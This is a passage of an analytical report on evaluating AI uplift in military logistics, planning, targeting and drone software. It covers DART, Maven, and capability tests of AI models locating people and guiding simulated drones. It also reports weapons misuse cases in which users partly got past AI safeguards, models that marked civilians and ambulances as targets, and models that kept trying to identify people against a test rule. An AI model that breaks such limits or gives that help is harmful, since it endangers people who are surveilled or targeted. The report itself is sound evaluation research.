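This division of labour avoids many arithmetic mistakes, but the model can still translate the problem wrongly, and the solver will then find the best answer to the wrong problem. Suppose the model's code omits the limits on how much each depot holds. On the original problem, the solver would still return the correct plan and cost of 1,600, because that plan stays within both limits. After the cut, the same code would produce a plan that sends 500 tonnes from a depot that holds 400. A test that checked only the first answer would miss the error, so an evaluator should run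 the model's code on several sets of figures and check each plan against the limits given in the problem.

Requests can also be ambiguous. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether a factory could be used "better", which might mean more cheaply, at higher volume or more evenly. They suggest training users to ask precise questions or having the system ask for clarification. A commander's request to supply a port "as safely as possible" would be ambiguous in the same way.

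### Microsoft's planners

Microsoft has used this approach in its cloud business, which ships servers to hundreds of data centres. Optimisation software chooses each order's supplier, delivery date and place in the building. The planners who oversee these decisions understand the business but often aren't experts in optimisation. When a decision puzzled them, they used to ask the engineers who built the software, and the exchange could take days.

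With the language model, planners get answers to common questions in minutes. Simchi-Levi and colleagues, three of whom worked at Microsoft, report that the system, which used GPT-4, was right about 90% of the time. They also report an estimate that it saved planners about 23% of the time they spent investigating these decisions. A second tool compares successive versions of the plan for future demand and explains what changed. This used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes.

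The saving was only 23%, even though answers that had taken days now took minutes, probably because the system supports only the most common what-if questions. If those answers became almost instant and the rest of the work didn't change, the questions must have taken up about a quarter of the planners' investigation time before.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. If errors were independent, a planner who asked ten questions would have a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The harm would depend on the type of error, since a planner would notice if code crashed but could easily miss a wrong cost. Simchi-Levi and colleagues write that the faster answers did not compromise accuracy, but they give no error rate for the engineers who used to answer the questions.

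Even so, the 23% figure is closer to a measurement of uplift than most of the military results are. It concerns working planners who already had good optimisation software, so the baseline is strong. The method behind the estimate is missing, as is a comparison group of planners who kept working the old way.

The planners mostly gained access to expertise they had previously relied on engineers to provide. A small state with few optimisation experts might gain even more, but only if it already had the rest of the system. Simchi-Levi and colleagues stress that the approach needs clean data and mature, reliable optimisation software. A language model can't supply basic data that a force lacks, such as how many trucks it has.

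Microsoft's system makes small changes to a mathematical description that experts have written and tested. Building a whole description from a planner's account is much harder. In July 2025, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that the technology could do this for simple supply chains but not reliably for complex industrial ones, and they had no good tools for checking the result. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and they left newer reasoning models for later study, so this finding may well be out of date.

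### Tests of models on optimisation problems

Researchers have built many tests of the harder task, in which a model reads a description and has to produce the mathematics. *OPT-Engine* (January 2026) cites results below 50% on the most difficult of them. By then, even small models with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored over 95% on MATH, a well-known set of competition problems. The paper also cites another test, IndustryOR, on which models have scored poorly although the mathematics is fairly straightforward. Its tasks are realistic and mix several kinds of constraint.

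That contrast suggests that models have more trouble working out which limits apply than doing the mathematics. Their weak results on forces and resources in MA-Bench, where they had to gather the facts from many documents, also suggest this. A textbook problem about depots A and B supplies every number in one paragraph, so a high score on such problems would be weak evidence that a model could gather the numbers itself.

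*OPT-Engine* criticises existing tests for relying on textbook-style problems of a fixed size. A model that reasons its way to a plan in words has to keep track of every road, which means 10,000 quantities for 50 depots and 200 towns, while a model that writes code for a solver needs almost the same few lines for 10,000 roads as for four. An evaluator who forbids the solver is therefore testing a much weaker system than a competent user would build, and the gap probably grows with the size of the problem.

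A correct description can also be too slow to use. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) examines this problem, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues also raise it. Suppose thirty identical trucks have to be divided among three roads. Code that counts the trucks on each road has 496 possibilities to consider, while code that names each truck has about 200 trillion, nearly all duplicates. Modern solvers detect some of this duplication, but a poor description can still increase the solving time from seconds to hours, and a staff replanning during an attack may not have that long. Tests should therefore record the solving time as well as the answer.

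None of these scores shows conclusively how a model would perform in use. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (October 2026) explicitly warns that its accuracy figures do not establish reliability in real deployments. The results below 50% are also at least a year old, so they are weak evidence about late-2026 models.

### DART and the Gulf War

Armed forces were using AI for transport planning long before language models. The best-known example is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (called ARPA for part of the 1990s). BBN, the company that led the work, reports in *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) that the agency held a workshop on AI and transport planning in December 1989, and that the developers demonstrated DART's concepts to US Transportation Command on 25 July and 3 August 1990.

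Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. The developers installed the first software at the command in mid-August, and the project soon switched to supporting Desert Shield, the movement of American forces to Saudi Arabia. After a hurried autumn of development, planners used DART for parts of the operation.

The task was to determine whether a deployment plan could be carried out with the available ships, aircraft and ports. Each plan was a large database listing what had to move, from where to where, and by what date. With DART, planners could view the database on a map, run a simulation to see which cargo would arrive late, then edit the plan and run it again. People still made most of the choices.

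*Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) states that creating or changing a plan on the older systems often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. It also states that the time between running a simulation and acting on its results had often been days, and that DART and a similar tool, JFAST, cut it to minutes. BBN's report describes a smaller improvement, with the DART workstations cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one.

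The two figures are compatible, because a planner who gets simulation results in minutes still has to read them and decide what to change. Berliner and colleagues write that the main limit had become the planners' skill with the new tools. But the figures come from DART's developers, who don't say how the times were measured or whether the plans got better.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Berliner and colleagues write that DART's main functions weren't new, since other systems already performed all of them in some form. They blame the old delays on a lack of modern workstations, databases and graphical displays, which make up most of their list of DART's improvements. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, instead credit AI research with major contributions to the system. Both accounts could be right, but measuring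 AI's contribution would have required comparing DART's users with planners who had the same new computers and databases without the AI techniques, and nobody seems to have done that.

The Automated Airload Planning System, a clearer case from the same war, arranged cargo inside aircraft so that the centre of gravity stayed within limits. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), the system cut the time needed to produce and modify load plans from about a week to about an hour. A computer can check whether a load balances, so it would be fairly easy to confirm that the faster plans were sound.

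### Did DART repay thirty years of AI research?

People often repeat that DART paid back everything the US government had spent on AI. Tate (1996), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, makes a slightly weaker claim in *Smart Planning*, the introduction to a volume of research from the same programme. He writes that DART's deployment repaid all US government investment in AI over a 30-year period, citing the Commerce Department's assessment.

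The Commerce Department's assessment is more cautious, saying in a single sentence that DART "reportedly more than offset" the money that ARPA alone had put into AI research over 30 years. Tate drops "reportedly" and extends the claim from one agency to the whole government. The assessment gives no calculation and doesn't identify who reported the saving. It also says DART scheduled all the personnel and materials sent from Europe to Saudi Arabia, whereas BBN, which had an incentive to overstate DART's role, credits it with only portions of the operation.

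The claim can be traced no further than that sentence from August 1994. In a DARPA interview (2007), Victor Reis, who ran the agency during the war, talks at some length about its wartime work. He describes infrared beacons that stopped American forces from firing on their own vehicles, and a computer reconstruction of a tank battle, but he doesn't mention DART. A project that had repaid three decades of research would have been an obvious one to mention, but Reis may simply have preferred other stories, so the omission doesn't refute the claim.

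The Commerce Department put the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year in the early 1990s. If ARPA spent an average of only a quarter of that a year for 30 years, which is a guess, the total would be roughly $900 million. Planners' time can't account for such a saving, because even a hundred planners at $100,000 each would cost only $10 million a year. DART would have had to save hundreds of millions of dollars on ships and aircraft, for example by avoiding half-empty voyages. That isn't impossible in a deployment of this size, but showing it would require comparing what the military shipped with what it would have shipped without DART.

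DART is therefore reasonable evidence that software can speed up transport planning in a real war. The payback claim is a rumour that a government department printed once, with a warning that later writers left out.

### The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool

The Pentagon is now testing a much more ambitious successor, the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, awarded two prototype contracts to Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs (Jamison, 2026, *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*). The value of the contracts is not public, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*.

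The tool is supposed to combine supply data from the services and commands, look for coming shortages and propose courses of action. ExecutiveGov reports that the tool must also adapt to new data as they arrive, which would require replanning. Logisticians from the Pacific and Northern Commands, the Defense Logistics Agency and US Army Europe and Africa are involved in the trials, which run until at least March 2027 (Federal News Network, *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain*, 2026).

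No measured results have appeared so far. Air Space Intelligence promises "realistic and actionable" courses of action in a press release carried by Soldier Systems' *ASI Awarded Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Prototype OTA* (2026), but the company is describing its own product. The most detailed user account comes from Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command, who told Federal News Network that he gives the developers feedback almost daily. He said when a disaster knocks out a road, railway or port, the AI can recommend solutions in seconds. A group of people with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks to trace every effect and write a new plan.

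Toomey's comparison has a similar weakness to the early claims about DART. Transport planners have had simulation software since 1990, so a spreadsheet may not represent the best tools available without the new system. Like the DASH figures, the "seconds" also leave out the time people need to check the recommendations.

He makes two other claims that the trials could test. One is that AI can spot conflicts in a deployment plan with thousands of rows, where people struggle to keep track of everything in time and space. Evaluators could plant errors in a plan, such as two units booked on one ship, and count how many of the errors logisticians find with and without the tool. They should also count false alarms, since a planner who has to dismiss 200 of them may miss the real conflict.

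The other claim is that AI judges courses of action more objectively, because people who have worked hard on a plan want it to win. That's a sensible worry about people, but the software isn't necessarily neutral. A tool that both proposes and judges plans may favour its own, as the judges in WARBENCH may have done. A simple check would be to have the tool rate each plan twice, once labelled as the staff's work and once as its own.

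Northern Command also wants a "sandbox" for hypothetical disruptions, kept separate from live data. It would suit the kind of test described for depots A and B. Organisers could close a port partway through a scenario, give one group of logisticians the prototype and another their usual tools, and compare how many tonnes arrive late. They could also look for points where several supply chains meet, which Toomey's command considers a major source of risk, by removing each point in turn and measuring the shortage. The same calculation would help an attacker, so published tests should use invented networks.

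### Predictive logistics in the Army

The US Army is pursuing a related idea called predictive logistics, in which software forecasts what units will need so that supplies can be sent before they ask. For example, it might estimate from a truck's mileage and repair history that its gearbox will fail within a month, so that a spare is waiting. Gallatin, a company founded in 2024, has a contract to supply the Army's III Corps with Navigator, its planning software, which draws data from the Army's existing systems. According to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*, the work still has to go through validation, so there is no result to report yet.

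Companies with more established products also have an interest in how people describe those products. DefenseScoop reported in June 2026 that a manager at Amazon's cloud division had highlighted the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant. In the same article, a speaker giving the Army's view said that having someone in the field who can change software on the spot is probably as important as having a mechanic. If so, the benefit of a predictive tool will depend partly on who is there to fix it, and a trial with the company's engineers beside the users will overstate the benefit to an ordinary unit.

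Forecasts also have checkable answers, but the share of correct predictions can be a misleading score. Suppose 10 of a unit's 100 trucks will break down next month. A program flags 20 trucks, and 8 of those break down. It catches most of the failures, but its predictions are correct for only 86 trucks because it raises 12 false alarms and misses 2 breakdowns. A program that never flagged a truck would be correct for 90. Evaluators should report the failures caught and the false alarms separately, and let the Army decide how many unnecessary spare parts it would carry to avoid one stranded truck.

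If mechanics replace a gearbox because the program forecast that it would fail, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Evaluators can instead test the program on old records by hiding the later months and comparing its forecasts with what happened. But peacetime records won't show how quickly trucks wear out on damaged roads under attack, when a unit would depend on the forecasts most.

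## Laboratory tests of targeting and weapons software

Most tests of planning and logistics concern legitimate staff who want to work faster or better, but AI developers also have reason to ask what their models could do for someone who means harm. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (10 September 2026) covers two such abilities: identifying and locating people from scraps of information, and writing software that flies small drones to a target.

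Anthropic tested four of its Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview) and open-weight models from Chinese developers, mainly Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't block a request or ban a user.

### Linking the accounts of invented people

The first test measures whether a model can tell which accounts on different platforms belong to the same person, and then sort people into targets of interest, their associates and bystanders. An AI model wrote the posts. They describe two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, so the task is closer to political surveillance than to finding a rocket team in the hills. There are 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the score is F1, which for links between accounts works out as

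F1 = 2 × correct links / (links proposed + true links)

If ten true links exist and a model proposes twelve, of which eight are right, it scores 16/22, or 0.73. The score penalizes missed and false links equally, which is convenient for ranking models but poorly reflects the consequences, since a missed link loses an investigator a lead while a false one can put an uninvolved person under suspicion.

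Mythos Preview did best at both linking and sorting. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and the invented people were more careful.

Because the test used invented people, it exposed nobody and the right answers were certain. It also made the writing stilted and repetitive, and Anthropic treats the results as a ranking of models, not as an estimate of how well they would do with real accounts. The ranking may also be biased, because if a Claude model wrote the posts, other Claude models might pick up its clues more easily than a rival's model would.

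The finding about speed is uncertain because nobody timed an analyst. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on a typical sample of 37,000 words, which a person would need about two and a half hours to read. A good analyst might skip most of the posts, or might need another day to compare them. The test also did not measure how accurate an analyst would be.

### Photographs and a borrowed human score

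The photograph test measures how well a model can identify where a picture was taken, without search tools or hidden location data. Anthropic used 6,000 public photographs from Flickr and took the correct answers from their location tags. A second set, newer than the models' training data, gave similar results, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores. The table also shows the results of a test on written posts.

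| Model | Photos: median error | Photos placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

No people took the photograph test. The human scores come from a 2024 study by Haas and colleagues, which covered 458 matches of GeoGuessr. In this online game, players guess where a street scene is. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players, 174 km for the next division, and 1,714 km for a much lower division.

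Players could look around and move within the scene, so they had more information than a single photograph gives. But the Flickr pictures could have been easier, because people tend to photograph things worth looking at, while a street scene may show only an empty road. Mythos Preview's error is a quarter of the champions', and Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. That seems likely, but showing the champions a few hundred of the same photographs would have been a much better check.

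The share of photographs placed within 1 km is also a better measure for targeting than the median error. An error of 37 km can span a whole city and its suburbs, which helps an investigator who knew only the continent but is useless for directing a strike. Kimi K3's median error is ten times that of the best model, Mythos Preview, but the gap is much smaller within 1 km, where Kimi K3 places 16.7% of photographs and Mythos Preview 23.7%. Even Mythos Preview is off by more than 1 km on about three in four photographs, and the scores don't show whether a user could tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

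### A week of posts from 2010

The posts come from GeoText, a public collection of location-tagged Twitter messages from 2010. Each model read a week of posts by each of 1,697 anonymous users and estimated where the user lived. Every model did far better than always guessing New York City, which gives a median error of 727 km.

The data have been public for so long that models might have memorised them. Anthropic checked by giving the models only the pseudonyms of 185 other users. No model did better than the New York guess, which suggests that they had inferred the locations from the posts.

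At least one of the six models in this test placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic judged 23 of these to be lucky guesses. Of the other 112, 95 had more or less stated their location. A patient person could have located most of those 95 by reading their posts, so the model mainly saves labour. That saving matters because, as Anthropic argues, the cost of analysts' time protects many people whose information isn't secret.

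The models could search the web, but a monitor rejected any query that contained a pseudonym or copied a string of words from a post. The models were also not allowed to identify anyone, although they regularly tried to. Anthropic thinks these limits lowered the scores and may have narrowed the gaps between models. But the people in the data had all switched on location tags, and the test kept only those with a clear home area, so they may have been easier to locate than most people. It is unclear which effect is larger.

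### Writing flight software

In each of the three flight tests, a model receives a written brief and a simulated quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors). It writes the flight software and revises the code after seeing the results of each test flight, up to a fixed number of flights.

The basic test is to reach a vehicle that someone has already picked out. Its nine settings range from a parked, brightly coloured car to vehicles that dodge or have camouflage. Each model made 540 launches, twelve in each of five trials per setting. A second test measures how often a drone drops a weight within five metres of a target.

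| Model | Reaching a vehicle: all nine settings | Reaching a vehicle: easiest setting | Dropping a weight: still target | Dropping a weight: moving target | Dropping a weight: hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 20% | 80% | Nearly all | 76% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 13% | 70% | 92% | 77% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 10% | 53% | Nearly all | 69% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 15% | 83% | 53% | Almost none |
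| Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 92% | Under half | Almost none |

Kimi K3's 1.6% is about nine hits, nearly all on the parked, bright car. No model consistently reached a vehicle that dodged, had camouflage or stood among decoys. Opus 5's 20% average therefore combines high scores on easy settings with scores near zero on hard ones, and would change with the mix of settings.

The first test also counts every launch, including those a model makes while it is still finding its mistakes. A model that missed six times, fixed the fault and then hit six times would score 50%, although its final software worked every time. The scores are probably too low for someone who could repeat the simulation all week and would care only about the final version. The third flight test, on navigation, instead allows twelve practice flights and then scores five new ones.

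Launches within a trial also share much of their code, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If we apply the same correction as for the War College's grades, again guessing a correlation of 0.5, the 540 launches count as about 83 independent ones. At that sample size, chance could explain Opus 5's lead over Mythos Preview, but not its larger lead over Kimi K3.

In the navigation test, the drone must reach a destination even if its satellite positioning fails or gives false readings. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 came within five metres on about a third of its flights. Kimi K3 ended more than 100 metres away under every kind of interference. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

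### From a simulator to a real drone

The simulation kept the work away from real weapons, but it distorts the scores in both directions. The task is easier because the simulated images are much simpler than a real camera's, and harder because the simulated camera is worse than those on many real drones. The models also had no internet access and no human partner, so Anthropic calls the results a floor. That floor applies only to what someone could achieve in this simulator, and finding out whether the same software would work outdoors would require tests on real hardware.

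Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* (July 2026) offers some evidence on that question from a different task, finding and following a person in an office. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, split the task into five parts and reproduced each in software. Its staff wrote reference solutions with help from coding agents, which is a more realistic standard than people working without AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the reference on four of the five parts in its best of ten runs, but on only three on average.

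Andon Labs then tried Fable 5's software on a real drone. The drone followed a person more closely than it did with the reference software, but it couldn't fly from one room to another, and it once flew into a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway. The fault came from mapping the office, the only part the model had failed in simulation.

The simulation identified the right weakness, but a mission succeeds only if every part works. If each of five parts worked 90% of the time and the failures were independent, the mission would succeed only 59% of the time. The project also used slow flights in a single office. An outdoor test, with wind and an uncooperative target, could easily reveal other problems.

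### Why the scores aren't uplift

The models worked alone in the September tests, so the tests provide neither of the two scores needed to calculate uplift. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly.

The comparisons with people are also weak. The photograph test takes its human scores from a game, the account test uses an estimate of reading time, and no engineer attempted the flight tests. Anthropic writes that for some tasks models can do what "historically, only a set of scarce, highly-trained human experts could do". That may be true, but the claim is based on general knowledge of who does such work rather than on the tests' measurements.

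The 47% that Opus 5 scored alone in the moving-car setting is compatible with either a large or a small gain for the person using it. In an invented example, a hobbyist's software would hit the car on 5% of launches without a model and 45% with Opus 5, while a specialist's would go from 60% to 65%. An actor who could buy a finished drone with guidance installed would gain almost nothing.

Biological risk testing has the same problem, despite its longer record. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up between about 40% and 80% of the biological risk tests that three leading developers described. Benchmark scores are easy to compare across models and over time, but Epoch AI considers it uncertain what they imply about actual risk. The September tests are more demanding than these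 benchmarks, but they too are better for ranking models than for estimating danger.

Anthropic has run the missing comparison, between teams with and without AI, on a harmless task. In *Project Fetch* (2025), the company randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked both to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, while the other completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

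This experiment measured uplift directly, but it compared only two teams on one day. The team without Claude had also just lost a tool its members used daily, and the organisers gave that team a hint after it got stuck. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.1, so the result is also old. The experiment, with its eight participants, is still better evidence about uplift than 540 launches by a model working alone.

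*DroneBench*, by the aerospace engineer Josh Holder, tested Claude models on four drone software tasks, most of which had taken Holder an hour or two each. The newest model, Opus 4.6, passed about 60% of the time. Holder thinks that models can help non-experts build such systems, but he doubts that this uplift is the main danger. He argues that a sufficiently motivated person could have done the same in 2022, because the knowledge amounts to a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and that a single drone can do only limited harm. He worries more about models controlling drones themselves.

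His objection shows that people can do some of this work without a model. It is weaker as an argument that uplift is small, because a "sufficiently motivated" person may still need months of study. If a model cuts that to an afternoon, more people will try. His tasks also didn't include reaching a vehicle that moves or hides, the task on which the models in Anthropic's tests differed most.

### Kimi K3 as part of the baseline

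The Kimi K3 results also matter for uplift because anyone with suitable computers can run the model, so it is among the "best other tools" of a person whom Anthropic has banned. Claude adds only its advantage over Kimi K3 for that person, and this advantage varies greatly by task. Claude's median error in locating people from their posts is about 6 km smaller. Claude scored 77% against Kimi K3's 53% on the weight-dropping test with a moving target, and 20% against 1.6% in reaching a vehicle. Blocking access to Claude would therefore do little to hinder someone trying to locate people from their posts, but it would hinder someone writing guidance software considerably more.

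That difference may not last, since a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was available by November. Anthropic also has a stake in the comparison. It designed the tests, it sells the models that did best, and the same article argues for protecting democracies' lead in chips. Outside researchers could check the photograph and text results, because both use public data.

### What users have tried to do

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own customers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

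The group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers for a guided rocket and two missile programmes. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. This is the only one of the six cases with a live firing. It doesn't show whether the fault was in the software Claude had helped to write or in the rocket.

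In the four weapons development cases, the people involved already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so they resemble the small state in the port example more than the novices. This fits the idea that a model helps most when it supplies the one thing an actor lacks, although four cases are too few to establish it.

The surveillance cases include clearer signs of uplift. A user with no knowledge of Arabic, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese government's interests, spent several days trying to recruit people in Syria, using Claude to write and translate the messages. Anthropic also says that a Chinese religious-affairs unit that once needed many teams of analysts now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. This compares work with and without AI, but includes no figure for the earlier output and no measure of the investigations' quality.

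The way these cases were selected limits all of this evidence. Anthropic says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. It can see only the misuse of Claude that it detects, so careful users and those who run open-weight models are missing. The cases are good evidence that weapons developers find models useful enough to evade a ban for, but not of how much the models sped up or improved their work.

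A Claude user in China built a suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The suite ranked targets and assigned aircraft to them across campaigns lasting several days, and the user changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. A Russian user had Claude help with procurement, including requests for quotes, tender documents and routes around European trade controls. The September tests cover neither the first user's work, which is close to operational planning, nor the second's, which is logistics.

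### The untested parts of the targeting cycle

The September tests concentrate on the start and end of the kill chain. The location tests involve finding people and fixing their position, but in cities and from old material. Anthropic notes that they don't represent determining a position in near-real time on a sparsely populated battlefield. The drone tests include tracking a vehicle and reaching it. No test requires a model to choose between targets, select a lawful means, exploit an opening or judge whether an action worked.

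The tests also leave out most of NATO's larger targeting cycle, including setting objectives and validating targets. They don't cover the logistics of getting drones, batteries and crews to the right place either. A model could therefore score 100% on every September test and still be unable to predict whether a strike would help reopen the port.

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the outside company Vals AI, describes a test of target selection in which models marked people and targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated. The models usually complied, and often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. This is mainly evidence about behaviour, because a model that marks an ambulance may have failed to recognise it or recognised it and marked it anyway. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate accuracy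 or compliance with the law of armed conflict, so the test can't measure how useful the models would be to a targeting staff.

Vals AI also observes that researchers have paid less attention to conventional weapons than to cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The gap is wider still for planning, since no AI developer or government institute appears to have published a comparable misuse test of campaign planning or military logistics. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the risks in Anthropic's August 2026 report as autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking capabilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

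Developers and governments may have run planning tests in secret, and a ministry would have good reasons not to publish one. Among public tests, MA-Bench comes closest to testing operational planning, but it goes no further than mission analysis. Developers apply their own risk thresholds when they decide whether to release a model. They can consult published scores for working out where a holiday photograph was taken or steering a simulated drone, but not for how much the model would help a small state schedule an invasion.

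## Evidence from deployed systems

Armed forces have used AI to find targets in real wars since at least 2017, and more recently to draft plans. Field evidence has an advantage over examinations and wargames because the opponents and the consequences are real. But it lacks a comparison, since the same campaign can't be repeated without the software, and most of the records that could help make up for this are secret.

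### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military started Project Maven to search drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes two kinds of software within the project. Computer-vision models label vehicles and other objects in images. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, puts those labels on a map along with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. By 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into it.

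The Pentagon has demonstrated how this works for a strike. A vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and an analyst checks the label. An officer selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel. The officer then orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. The system could help with most of the kill chain against the rocket team near the damaged port, though people would still have to validate the target.

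The language model works mainly with text and accumulated labels. It runs inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, where users can ask questions in ordinary language, upload documents, and build assistants for routine jobs. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that a model can look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. At the port, a vision model might label forty trucks over a month, and the language model might find that several of them gather at one bridge the night before each attack.

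Anthropic's Claude filled this role in the 2026 war with Iran, although a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already put its future there in doubt. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes.

An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. CSIS repeats these figures without giving timings to support them. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If those proportions are exact, software that cut the collecting in a 100-hour job from 97 hours to 7 would make an analyst ten times faster without improving the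 analysis. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Much of the gain could therefore come from linking databases, as much of DART's may have in 1990.

### How far its use has spread

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February.

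But Palantir says the number of users had already been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September 2026. User growth was apparently no faster during the war than before it, so the growth isn't evidence that the war persuaded people of the software's value.

The number of accounts also doesn't measure how people use them. Soldiers in an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division built tools in Maven that combine records of personnel, equipment and property, and unit leaders told DefenseScoop that the tools reduce staff work. That is useful, but it is very different from planning a campaign. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Coast Guard is still seeking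 the system, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use of Maven on classified networks rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold and at one point reached 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write. Split equally among 80,000 people, that would be 250,000 tokens each per day, about as much as a heavy user who writes software with AI. Most officers presumably used far less, so automated agents reading reports may account for much of the total. Tokens measure how much text the models processed, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of the results.

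Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that the department is "really good" at tactical uses. He said it is not good at connecting its supply chains, from procurement onwards, to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Maven therefore provides more evidence about targeting than about operational planning or logistics.

### GenAI.mil and Thunderforge

The Pentagon also gives its staff commercial models for ordinary office work through the GenAI.mil platform. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department announced on 31 August 2026 that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok would be added, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

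Published counts of GenAI.mil's users conflict. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports 1.5 million daily users in June 2026. In the same month, the Department of War (2026) wrote that over 1.6 million people had used the platform at least once. Both could be true only if more than nine in ten of those people used it daily. The 1.5 million figure is more likely the total number who had ever used it. The count in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is clearer because it covers a stated period.

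Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that nobody yet knows whether the resulting work is any good. The 1,775% is the increase from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026) to 1.5 million, so it measures adoption, not benefit. The department also says the platform has cut many tasks from months to days, but it doesn't name the tasks or explain how they were timed.

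Thunderforge is much closer to operational planning. The Defense Innovation Unit announced the prototype, led by Scale AI, in March 2025. Its AI agents would help staffs draft and wargame plans, starting with the Indo-Pacific and European Commands. The announcement shows that the Pentagon wanted such a tool, but not that a staff has planned a campaign with one. Even the best model on MA-Bench left out much of what a good mission analysis needs, so people using a tool based on similar models would have to add much of it themselves. Palantir's product documents also list "deliberate planning" among Maven's basic capabilities, but this is the vendor's own claim.

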